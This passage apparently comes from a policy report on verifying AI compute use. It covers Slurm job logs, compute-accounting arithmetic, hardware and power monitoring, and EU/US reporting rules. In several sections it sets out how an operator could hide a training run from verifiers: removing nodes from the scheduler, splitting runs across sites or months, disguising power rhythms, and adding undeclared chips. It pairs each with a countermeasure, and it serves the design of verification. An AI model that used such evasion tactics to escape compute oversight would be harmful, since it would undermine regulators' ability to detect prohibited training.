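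Job numbers are more useful when combined with commitments. If each hourly message included the highest job number Slurm had assigned so far, the operator could not later pretend the log had ended earlier. The verifier could also ask about a missing number within the hour, while the people who ran the job still remembered it.

### Two security flaws

The value of a job log also depends on whether Slurm correctly identifies administrators and the senders of requests. Researchers have recently found flaws in both checks.

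In Slurm's accounting system, a coordinator is a user who can manage the members of a particular account but not the whole system. Wickberg, SchedMD's chief technology officer, reported that a mistake in the permission checks could let a coordinator promote a user to administrator. SchedMD fixed this in versions 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity, at 4.2 out of 10. Ubuntu has fixed its packages for 22.04 and 24.04 but not for 24.10 or 25.04, which it no longer supports.

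The other flaw is in MUNGE, the program that many Slurm sites use to confirm which user sent a message. Dunlap (2026), who maintains MUNGE, warns in *CVE-2026-25506* that someone with access to an affected machine could obtain secret key material and use it to impersonate any user. OSG (2026), a consortium that supports shared research computing, rates the flaw as high risk and notes that "any user" includes root. Dunlap had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw, which affects versions 0.5 to 0.5.17. Version 0.5.18 fixes it.

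The MUNGE flaw makes the User field in a job record slightly less reliable, because on an affected machine someone logged in as a different user could have sent the request. It doesn't affect the fields that describe what Slurm allocated.

Neither flaw makes much difference if the operator is dishonest, because its administrators already have these powers. The flaws matter when an honest operator says that only three people could have altered the records, or that a job under Chen's name must have been Chen's. The verifier should then ask which software versions were running at the time and whether anyone's privileges had changed unexpectedly. For MUNGE, the verifier also needs to know when the operator replaced its keys. Dunlap advises sites to replace them after installing the update, because a key stolen earlier would otherwise keep working.

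## Do the recorded hours add up to the whole cluster?

Protecting the log doesn't reveal jobs that were never recorded, but a verifier can look for them by subtracting the chip-hours it can account for from the cluster's total. The ten-node cluster has 80 accelerators, so over the 720 hours of June it had 57,600 chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm what used 55,000 of them, any other work must have fit into the remaining 2,600.

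This is compute accounting. The verifier calculates

remainder = total chip-hours − chip-hours of verified work

and checks whether the remainder is too small for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart describe this as the main argument an operator would make, and note that it is often hard to make well.

Some people use the term more loosely to mean measuring how much computation a customer used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a cloud company would estimate each customer's FLOP from allocation logs, bills and usage data. Such an audit could show that one customer stayed below a limit on that company's machines, but not what the rest of the machines were doing. That is why Baker and colleagues compare the computation available with the amount explained.

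### A balance for the ten-node cluster

Slurm's utilisation report divides a cluster's time into categories, which SchedMD's *sreport* defines. The table shows these categories for the ten-node cluster in June, with invented figures in chip-hours. In all three versions, someone trained a model on six nodes for two weeks without submitting a job.

| Category | What Slurm counts | Run started by hand on idle nodes | Nodes marked as faulty first | Nodes removed from Slurm first |
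|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated | A job or an ordinary reservation holds the node | 34,560 | 34,560 | 34,560 |
| Planned | The node is free, but waiting jobs can't start because of their size or length | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Down | The node is marked as down or fully withdrawn from use | 1,728 | 17,856 | 1,728 |
| Planned down | The node is in a maintenance reservation or powered down | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
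| Idle | None of the above | 19,008 | 2,880 | 2,880 |
| Total reported | All the time Slurm has records for | 57,600 | 57,600 | 41,472 |

The hidden run used 16,128 chip-hours, which appear as idle time in the first version and as down time in the second. In the third, they are missing from Slurm's total because Slurm counts a node only while it belongs to the cluster. The verifier should therefore calculate the 57,600 chip-hours from an independent count of the accelerators rather than accept Slurm's total.

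The "allocated" row can also hide unrecorded work. It includes time when nodes are reserved for particular users, even if no job is running on them. An administrator could reserve the six nodes for two weeks and start the run by hand, and the report would list the hours as allocated. To catch this, the verifier should add up the individual job records and treat the rest of the allocated time as unexplained.

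By default, the report counts processors rather than accelerators, and usage of the two can differ greatly. *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, a thread on the Slurm mailing list, includes one day's report from a cluster called niflheim in May 2021. Jobs held 98.22% of the cluster's processor time and no processor time was idle, but 13.38% of its memory was idle. Accelerators can likewise be free on a node whose processors are all taken, so the verifier should ask for the report in accelerator-hours.

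### How many hours does verified work explain?

A job record alone doesn't verify the hours it lists, because a hidden run could use the spare hours in an oversized allocation. The verifier has to confirm the declared work, perhaps by re-running part of it, and then estimate how many of the allocated hours that work required.

Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. One uses only the declared work and the chip's specifications:

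chip-hours explained = verified FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × a high estimate of utilisation)

The other two rely on physical measurements, such as power draw, which also work better when the verifier can check the declared work. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), power readings place a much tighter limit on how much computation could be hidden when the verifier re-runs the declared work.

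Under this formula, an honest operator can fail if the verifier assumes too high a utilisation. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 43% utilisation, the highest figure Meta reported for the run, the FLOP would account for 24.8 million chip-hours. The remaining 6.0 million would fall just short of the 6.5 million needed to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation. At an assumed 60%, the FLOP would account for only 17.8 million chip-hours, leaving 13.0 million, enough to hide a run of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta might therefore pass at 43% and fail at 60%.

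Baker and colleagues propose estimating the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping operators reach it, possibly with compensation. They acknowledge that doing this between countries would mean transferring technology, which seems a serious obstacle if the countries are rivals.

Part of the gap comes from calculations that a training program repeats to save memory, as in the PaLM run. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could exploit the difference between the operations a workload requires and those the chips perform. The operator might claim to have repeated many calculations, skip them, and use the saved time for something else.

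An operator could also exaggerate the declared work itself. Baker and colleagues give several examples, with possible checks:

- It could claim to have run the same workload more often than it did. The verifier could look for near-duplicates and limit how many it accepts.
- It could submit code containing useless calculations that it never performed. The verifier would have to find them by inspecting the code, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest of these checks.
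- It could declare inference whose answers it could predict cheaply without running the full model. The verifier could ask for the model's intermediate results as well as its answers.

Even honest work may be difficult to verify. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* breaks down the accelerator time on the larger of Meta's two clusters by how each job ended. Jobs that completed normally accounted for only 15.7% of the time. Another 21.1% went to jobs that failed without an identified hardware cause, 18.7% to jobs ended by hardware failures, and 18.0% to jobs that Slurm stopped to make room for higher-priority ones.

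Much of that time was still useful. The researchers say larger jobs typically saved their progress every hour, so a long run could continue after an interruption, and a verifier could check the saved copies. But an experiment that crashed before saving anything leaves little to re-run. An operator that keeps only the finished models may be unable to verify a large share of its own honest work.

### How small must the remainder be?

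At 40% utilisation in BF16, an H100 performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need

10²⁵ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 million chip-hours

A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, so the run would use 3.3% of its capacity. The table gives the same calculation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and for NVIDIA's newer B300. The figures in the Beam technical report imply that a B300 peaks at about 2,250 trillion BF16 operations per second.

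| Hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Time on all 100,000 chips | Share of 90 days' capacity | Chips needed for the full 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s | 7.0 million | 2.9 days | 3.3% | 3,250 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 70 million | 29 days | 33% | 32,500 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP on B300s | 3.1 million | 1.3 days | 1.4% | 1,430 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on B300s | 31 million | 13 days | 14% | 14,300 |

The fourth column gives the verifier's tolerance. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the H100 cluster, the verifier must explain at least 96.7% of the chip-hours. On the B300 cluster, the figure is 98.6%. Faster chips make the test harder because each unexplained chip-hour could contain more computation.

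These tolerances may be too generous. If the hidden run reached 60% utilisation, the 3.3% would fall to 2.2%. If it used FP8 at 40% of that format's higher peak, the figure would fall to 1.6%. A cautious verifier would need to assume one of these cases, unless it had good evidence that the operator couldn't train so efficiently.

If a rule aims to prevent a certain level of capability, its FLOP threshold will also need to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, the 3.3% tolerance would fall to 1.1% after one year and less than 0.4% after two, even if the cluster stayed the same.

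### What honest clusters leave over

Meta's study covers 11 months up to 2024 on two research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and the other with about 8,000. Average utilisation was 83% and 85% respectively, even though there was enough work to fill both clusters. The study doesn't define utilisation precisely, but it presumably means the share of accelerators that jobs held. Accelerators could be free while jobs waited, because a large job needs all its accelerators at once and Meta limited how many each project could use. Failed nodes also left service until they passed their health checks.

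If 17% of the capacity of our 100,000-chip H100 cluster were similarly unallocated over 90 days, the unallocated time would total 36.7 million chip-hours. That is more than five times what a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs, but only about half of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. On B300s, the same 17% would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run too. These comparisons assume that the verifier can confirm all the allocated work, which it probably can't.

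A dedicated training cluster can do much better. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran large-scale training on 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators from March to early August 2025. Accelerators were available 86.3% of the time in the first month and 98.3% in the last, after engineers automated the replacement of faulty nodes. They were active for more than 99% of the hours that jobs held them, though an active accelerator may still do arithmetic inefficiently. If unavailability were the only loss, the last month's remainder would be 1.7%, which is within the H100 tolerance for 10²⁵ FLOP but above the 1.4% tolerance for B300s.

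So at this scale, ordinary research clusters would fail a test for a 10²⁵ FLOP run even if nobody had done anything wrong, and only a very well-run training cluster would come close to passing. To pass, an operator would need to explain the hours in which its chips did no declared work.

The secure processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could verify that a chip had been idle or offline, whereas Slurm's idle category shows only that Slurm hadn't assigned the node. If some chips' network links are limited in the way Scher and Thiergart suggest, the verifier could also exclude those chips' hours without finding out what they were doing.

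Suppose that, over 90 days, the 100,000-chip H100 cluster spent 70% of its chip-hours on verified work, 20% in groups with restricted network links and 5% verifiably switched off. The remaining 5%, or 10.8 million chip-hours, would still be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the operator would only have to explain another 3.8 million chip-hours to get below the tolerance.

### Missing accelerators

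The calculation assumes that the verifier knows how many accelerators there are. If the operator had 103,250 H100s and declared 100,000, the other 3,250 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and the declared cluster's hours could still add up exactly.

The margin is smaller than some ordinary differences in inventory. For example, the training cluster mentioned earlier, with 60 nodes in use and three spares, would have 5% more accelerators than its main job uses. The verifier therefore needs a chip count from outside the scheduler, such as the sales records that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes comparing with declared clusters.

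Hidden chips can also help an operator that doesn't have enough of them for a whole run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that an operator could add older, unregistered chips to a run on registered ones and push it over a threshold without the regulator knowing. For example, if an operator declares a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the verifier confirms every hour of it on the known cluster, about 2,100 undeclared A100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days could add another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 10²⁵. The known cluster might still have no unexplained hours.

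*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that regulators would very likely know about large clusters under an international agreement, but that violators might keep small secret ones. It suggests a violator could do prohibited research on the secret machines and then use the results in a larger run on the monitored cluster. The declared run would explain the monitored hours, but compute accounting couldn't show where the run's methods came from.

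### Runs divided among clusters and periods

Scher and Thiergart consider a run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site has 10.8 million chip-hours in 90 days. If 5% were unexplained, that would be 540,000 chip-hours per site, far below the 7.0 million needed for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who tested each site separately would therefore pass all 20.

Together, their remainders come to 10.8 million chip-hours. Splitting the run across clusters would make it less efficient, but even if it took 30% more chip-hours, a penalty that Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily bear, it would need only 9.1 million. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders of all the clusters that might co-operate, including those of different companies if a government could be directing them. For a run without the efficiency penalty, the tolerance is still about 3.3% of the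 combined capacity, however many sites share the run.

Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for violations split between known and hidden clusters, for example by halving the threshold for each. If the full threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, the verifier would accept at most 3.5 million unexplained chip-hours on the known clusters, and would need to be confident that nobody had more than about 1,600 undeclared chips running for the whole 90 days.

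An operator can also spread a run over several months. If 40% of the ten-node cluster's hours were unallocated every month, as in the table for June, that would be 23,040 chip-hours a month. The 70-billion-parameter run needs about 87,500 chip-hours, so it would take four months of unallocated hours to fit it.

The same is true of larger clusters. On Meta's 16,000-chip cluster, 17% of 90 days' capacity would be about 5.9 million A100-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Over a full year, the remainder would just reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier should therefore carry the remainder forward from one period to the next, for as long as a run might last. Accounting over a full year instead of 90 days would reduce the tolerance for the 100,000-chip H100 cluster from 3.3% to 0.8%.

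Longer periods are harder on honest operators, because their small losses accumulate. They are also inconvenient for cheats, because a model trained slowly on spare hours may be out of date when it is finished. A verifier that believed nobody would spend more than six months on a hidden run could use a tolerance of about 1.6%, but it couldn't confirm that belief from the logs.

### When the remainder is large

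Even a large remainder puts an upper limit on hidden computation. On the 100,000-chip H100 cluster, a 17% remainder could hold about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 8 × 10²⁵ at 60%. If the rest of the accounting was sound, a verifier could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 on those machines in that period, but not one of 10²⁵.

The number of unexplained hours matters more than their percentage. The ten-node cluster's unallocated 40% in June amounts to about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of what the 70-billion-parameter run requires. Most of a small cluster's hours can go unexplained for a month without leaving room for a large run, but a few percent of a very large cluster's hours may be enough for one.

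The verifier can learn more from when and where the unexplained hours occurred. Job records list each job's nodes and times, so they show when each node had no recorded job. Routine failures tend to produce short gaps on different nodes, while an unrecorded training run works best on a group of nodes that are free at the same time for days or weeks. A careful operator could move the run from node to node to make the gaps look random. The extra interruptions might be tolerable, since large jobs on Meta's clusters often had to restart after failures anyway.

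Even so, a verifier with limited time can use the pattern to decide where to start. In the ten-node cluster, six nodes were free for the same fortnight in June, and those hours make up 70% of the month's unallocated time. The verifier could first ask the operator what those six nodes were doing.

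## What can check the records independently?

If the verifier asks what the six nodes were doing, the operator might say they were idle and produce login logs and telemetry that agree. But this agreement would be weak evidence, because all of these records come from software the operator controls, and a careful operator could make them match.

The verifier needs evidence the operator couldn't have written. It could come from a sensor outside the machines, a tap on the network cables, a protected part of the chip, or the verifier rerunning a declared job. Most of these methods are still laboratory experiments or designs on paper.

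### Power entering the building

A power meter might reveal training on nodes logged as idle or as answering customers. When many accelerators train one model, they alternate together between computing and exchanging results. They draw more power while computing, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because the software keeps adding and removing requests.

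*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated power readings. The rhythm of a real run drifts because every step waits for the slowest accelerator, and heat or a fault can slow an accelerator for hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

Their own method follows the drift by dividing a five-minute reading into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measuring how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the best path from frame to frame, with a penalty for jumping between frequencies. Training usually produces a high-scoring path, and inference rarely does.

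When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter only had to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But a day contains 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one at a 1% rate would give an honest operator about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's readings into one test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

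They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, most of which barely worked. The most effective hid 73% of the five-minute readings, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the others. In a test with a very small model, training with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for large models, a hidden run that would otherwise take 3.3% of a cluster's chip-hours would take about 6.4%, making it easier to find by compute accounting.

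All of these power readings came from a mathematical model. Its training half uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The hidden run also normally made up 90% of the load, and never less than 20%. A run on 3,250 of 100,000 accelerators would draw only about 3% of the power, so the verifier might need separate meters on smaller groups of machines.

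Other regular loads, including some kinds of bulk inference, can also trigger the alarm. If the operator has declared some training, the meter will pick up the rhythm of that training, and a second run hidden beside it would be hard to detect. The method is therefore most useful at a site where the operator claims to do no large-scale training.

### Current in one accelerator's cable

A sensor on a single accelerator can test the log more directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports an experiment with a probe clamped around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current while the accelerator was idle, ran inference with a small language model, trained that model, or ran other programs.

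The detection software learned only from recordings of the declared work, inference and idling, so it needed no examples of training or of ways to hide it. It scored each new five-second stretch by how much it differed from those recordings, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches differed too much.

In the continuous test, the accelerator switched from declared inference to training 188 times, for five seconds to four minutes each time. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

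That false-alarm rate was measured mostly on an idle accelerator, which ran inference for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of six an hour. With a probe on each of the ten-node cluster's 80 accelerators, even one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours would add up to about 6,500 in June. The verifier could easily tell these from 48 accelerators in constant alarm for two weeks, but a run split into many short pieces would be harder to pick out.

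An alarm means that the accelerator did undeclared work, which might not be training. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. This suits a verifier testing a job log, because any mismatch could point to a missing record or a false description.

The weak point is the reference recording, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own accelerator. If the recording leaves out some declared work, false alarms make the mistake obvious. When the reference didn't include idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the accelerator was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training while raising no alarms on declared work, which makes the failure hard to notice.

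The verifier can test for a faulty monitor by having the operator run some known training. One faulty monitor in the experiment flagged only 0.17% of this training, so the test would have exposed the fault. Another monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but still missed a disguised run, so passing the test isn't enough. The verifier also has to supervise the reference recording and spread it over several days, because a reference made from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

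The experiment used one accelerator, a model with 168 million parameters, and disguises that nobody had tuned to defeat this monitor. A company that serves dozens of models would need a reference covering all of them, and the experiment didn't test how well the method works with such a reference.

### How much computation can a power reading rule out?

Both experiments looked for a pattern in the power supply. But compute accounting requires measuring how much computation took place, and power is a poor guide to that.

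*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured energy use of 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on A100 accelerators, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers being multiplied. The same amount of electricity could therefore power a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

Suppose an honest operator's declared work could cost anywhere from a low to a high amount of energy per operation. The verifier has to accept any reading up to the high figure. If the work really costs the low figure, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

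hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (high cost − low cost) + spare overhead energy) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

The spare overhead exists because the verifier knows the accelerator's idle power only within a range. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

For declared work in a 16-bit format, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden operation could use as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, and the power reading can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity, a figure that can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format. This is a cautious upper limit that a real operator might not be able to reach, but Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than a run with no hidden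 work.

Re-running the declared work and measuring its power use lowers the limit from 116% to 34%, but only if the verifier also knows the accelerator's clock speed during the original run. No method for establishing that speed is ready to use, and without it the limit stays at about 100%. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power, the limit falls to 5.9%.

On the 100,000-chip H100 cluster, even 5.9% would come to about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, more than four times the run the verifier wants to rule out. Nobody has shown that the A100 figure applies to H100s or to whole clusters. The measurements also came from a counter on the chip, while a verifier would use an outside meter that picks up cooling too, which would probably loosen the limit. For now, it seems much more practical to use power readings to identify suspicious nodes than to account for the last few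 percent of a cluster's chip-hours.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash the contents of all traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick any hash and require the operator to supply the data behind it to a secure facility, which would check whether a declared job produces that data. If none does, the operator may have run an unrecorded job or described a job falsely.

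The design doesn't require the two sides to trust any processor in common. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so the operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the hashes are right. The device also overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides help generate. It sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

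These taps don't cover traffic between accelerators, so, like Alibaba's firewall, they would miss a training run that kept its data and model inside the cluster. The operator would presumably want to use the model eventually, and the taps are meant to make the model hard to get out of the building. But answers from honest inference vary slightly between runs, and an operator could hide data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

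Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Many of the components already exist, but the complete system exists only as a design. Taps between the accelerators would be better at finding hidden training, but they leave those to later work.

### Re-running declared jobs

Re-running a job can expose a false description. If the operator says that a job called "customer-inference" answered a million requests, the verifier can run the declared model on a sample of them and compare its answers with the originals. The chip-hours used in the re-run can also show that the job was allocated more computing capacity than it needed.

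Rerunning an honestly reported job may not give exactly the same result. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a small change can make a language model produce a different word. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is often exactly repeatable if the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. They add that the AI company DeepSeek has released software whose results don't depend on how requests are grouped. The operator would still have to record the batches, software versions, random seeds and how it divided the work among accelerators.

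The verifier can re-run short stretches of training between saved copies of the model, rather than repeat the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original. Suppose Chen's job saved a copy every hour for 336 hours, and the operator's account is false for 10% of those hours. If the verifier re-ran 29 hours chosen at random, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the false hours. This would take 29 × 48 = 1,392 chip-hours, or about 9% of the original job.

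A verifier can't re-run a job that has no record, so re-running helps to find such jobs only through compute accounting.

### Meters and snapshots on the chip

An accelerator could also keep its own record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a meter that would count clock cycles or some other measure of activity in a protected part of the chip. The chip would sign each count with its own private key so the verifier could tell if anyone had changed it. If the log listed an accelerator as idle for two weeks while its signed count kept rising, the verifier would know a record was missing.

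The count wouldn't show what the accelerator had been doing, so it would be little help against a false description. The operator might also try to tamper with the meter, or divide a run among several data centres so that no single set of counts looked suspicious. O'Gara and colleagues list two open research questions: what to count, and how to count it securely across many accelerators.

Shavit made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip and save the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep this snapshot, and the chip would store its hash. An inspector could later read the hashes from a random sample of chips and ask for the training data, settings and saved copies that led to each snapshot. The inspector would then check whether training with those inputs produces the same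 model.

A single snapshot from a hidden run could expose it, even if the run's record was missing, deleted or false. Shavit calculates that a verifier would need to inspect about 770 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of PaLM, about a quarter as large, the verifier would need to inspect nearly 3,000 a year. The calculation assumes inspectors would notice if someone had tampered with a chip.

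Shavit left several problems open, including how the chip can find the model in its memory and how it can tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. In their paper on the limits of power readings, Kimpson and colleagues say that the protected monitoring software such schemes depend on doesn't yet exist.

| Method | Failure it could expose | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
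| Power meter for the building | Training on nodes listed as idle or running inference | Simulation |
| Current probe on each accelerator | Work with no record or a false description | Experiment on one accelerator |
| Traffic fingerprints | Results of unrecorded work leaving the building | Design on paper |
| Re-running jobs | False descriptions and exaggerated hours | Works for some inference under fixed conditions |
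| Meters on the chip | Activity with no record | Proposal |
| Snapshots on the chip | Training with a missing, deleted or false record | Proposal |

### Random spot checks

A verifier that can't watch every node all the time could check random nodes at random moments. Suppose that 3.3% of the cluster's node-time is hidden, which is the tolerance for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the 100,000-chip H100 cluster. Each check then has a 96.7% chance of missing the run, and the chance that 90 checks meet it at least once is

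1 − 0.967⁹⁰ ≈ 95%

That is one check a day for 90 days. With 30 checks, the chance would be only 63%, and reaching 99% would take 138.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. An operator could use every accelerator at once and finish the whole hidden run in about three days. If the verifier checked 90 nodes on a single day, either all of them would be running it or none would, so the chance of catching it would be about 3%. The verifier therefore has to choose both the nodes and the times at random.

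It also assumes that the operator gets no warning. If the operator could stop the run before half of the checks, the verifier would need 180 checks for the same 95% chance. An inspector who has to sign in at the gate may give the operator several minutes' notice. Sensors already in place avoid this problem. Snapshots would too, because the evidence would still be on the chip when the inspector arrived.

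Finally, the inspector has to recognise the hidden work. The inspector can't rely on the node's list of running programs, because anyone with root access can falsify it. Instead, the inspector could use the verifier's own current probe, or have the operator hand over the job's inputs for a re-run. If the inspector recognised hidden work only half the time, the verifier would again need 180 checks. If 1% of checks on honest nodes raised a false suspicion, 90 checks would produce at least one about 60% of the time, so the verifier needs a way to follow up a suspicious result before accusing anyone.

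### What the log adds to a measurement

A verifier needs to know what an accelerator should have been doing to tell whether its activity is suspicious. Suppose a probe on node03 picks up heavy activity on 15 June. Without a log, the operator can say that an engineer was running a burn-in test. But if the log lists node03 as idle that day, the probe reading contradicts it, and the operator has to explain both the activity and the missing entry.

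The verifier compares each measurement with what the operator declared in the log. This works only if the operator commits to each entry when the job starts, before learning what the verifier has measured.

The entries also have to be specific. An entry labelled only "customer-inference" is compatible with almost any reading from a busy accelerator. Using the current probe requires knowing which of the recorded workloads to expect, a limit based on power requires the number format, and a re-run requires the model, the inputs and the random seed. An operator that wanted to pass these checks would have to record much more than Slurm does by default.

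A detailed log makes it harder to hide a run, because a false entry has to agree with several kinds of evidence. If the operator records the training on six nodes as inference, it has to disguise the rhythm in the power supply and also produce two weeks of answers that the declared model would really give. It is unclear how much harder this makes cheating, because each of the 2026 experiments tested only one kind of measurement.

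Accelerators that appear in no log have no entries that a measurement could contradict, but a meter on the building's main supply might still register their power draw if they are in the same building.

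## Who asks for these records today?

An operator has little reason to prepare such detailed records for an outsider unless somebody can demand them. The EU and US rules on AI computing mostly require estimates, lists of chips and information about customers. They don't require an operator to prove that nothing ran beyond what it reported.

### The EU's compute estimate

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

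The company can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, or estimate the operations from the model's design, for example with the six-operations rule. The guidelines apply the first method to an image model whose published documentation reported 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission assumed a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gave about 10²³ FLOP. It made this estimate from the developer's reported total and its own assumptions, without needing job records.

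The guidelines call the last factor "GPU utilisation" without defining it. For Chen's job, using nvidia-smi's figure of the same name (98%) instead of the share of useful arithmetic (40%) would more than double the estimate.

The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the company's best judgement. A company that reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 30% is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than an entire run at the threshold. This margin is reasonable for an estimate that a company may have to make before training starts, but it is much too wide for compute accounting.

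The total should include all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the work of generating all 100. It can leave out:

- evaluations of the model
- failed experiments, and research that only taught its staff something
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers
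- calculations repeated to save memory, so PaLM's lower utilisation figure is the relevant one

A company could honestly spend a large share of its cluster's time on work that no estimate includes. To rule out a hidden run, a verifier would have to account for those hours too.

The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes the method. Under the guidelines, companies should also document their assumptions, and those below the threshold should monitor their computing closely in case they cross it. An engineer would probably consult job records to do this, but the instructions for estimating compute don't require the company to keep or submit them.

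The Commission can also request information from companies. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could presumably ask for job records during an investigation, but it would first need reason to suspect an unreported run.

Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on companies to report their own compute, and that none had an independent way to check whether companies had disclosed every relevant run. The US reporting requirement came from an executive order that the government revoked in January 2025, and the UK's arrangement is voluntary. Ansari's comparison leaves out state laws, such as Illinois's audit law for frontier developers. That law would help check whether disclosures are complete only if the auditors could see records of all a developer's workloads.

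### US rules for chips sent abroad

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced chips, created a scheme that let approved data centres abroad receive them without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required each approved data centre to report twice a year on its chip inventory, when the chips had arrived and who had received them. The report also had to describe how the data centre was using its computing capacity and what each customer was doing with it. BIS could review the records on site.

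These reports would have contained some information about both computing capacity and the work that used it. But the rule did not mention job records, and a written description of the work doesn't give a verifier chip-hours to subtract from the total.

A stricter version followed in January 2025. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required approved companies to count their chips at each facility twice a year, including any they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. They also had to "generate logs and other records of usage", keep their compliance records for five years and co-operate with audits. The log requirement was part of a list of cybersecurity measures, so it is unclear whether it covered every job. If it did, a site that purged its Slurm database after six months would have had to keep the archived records for years.

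BIS never tested these requirements in practice. They belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls that "has never been enforced", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the new rule also removed the approval scheme for data centres.

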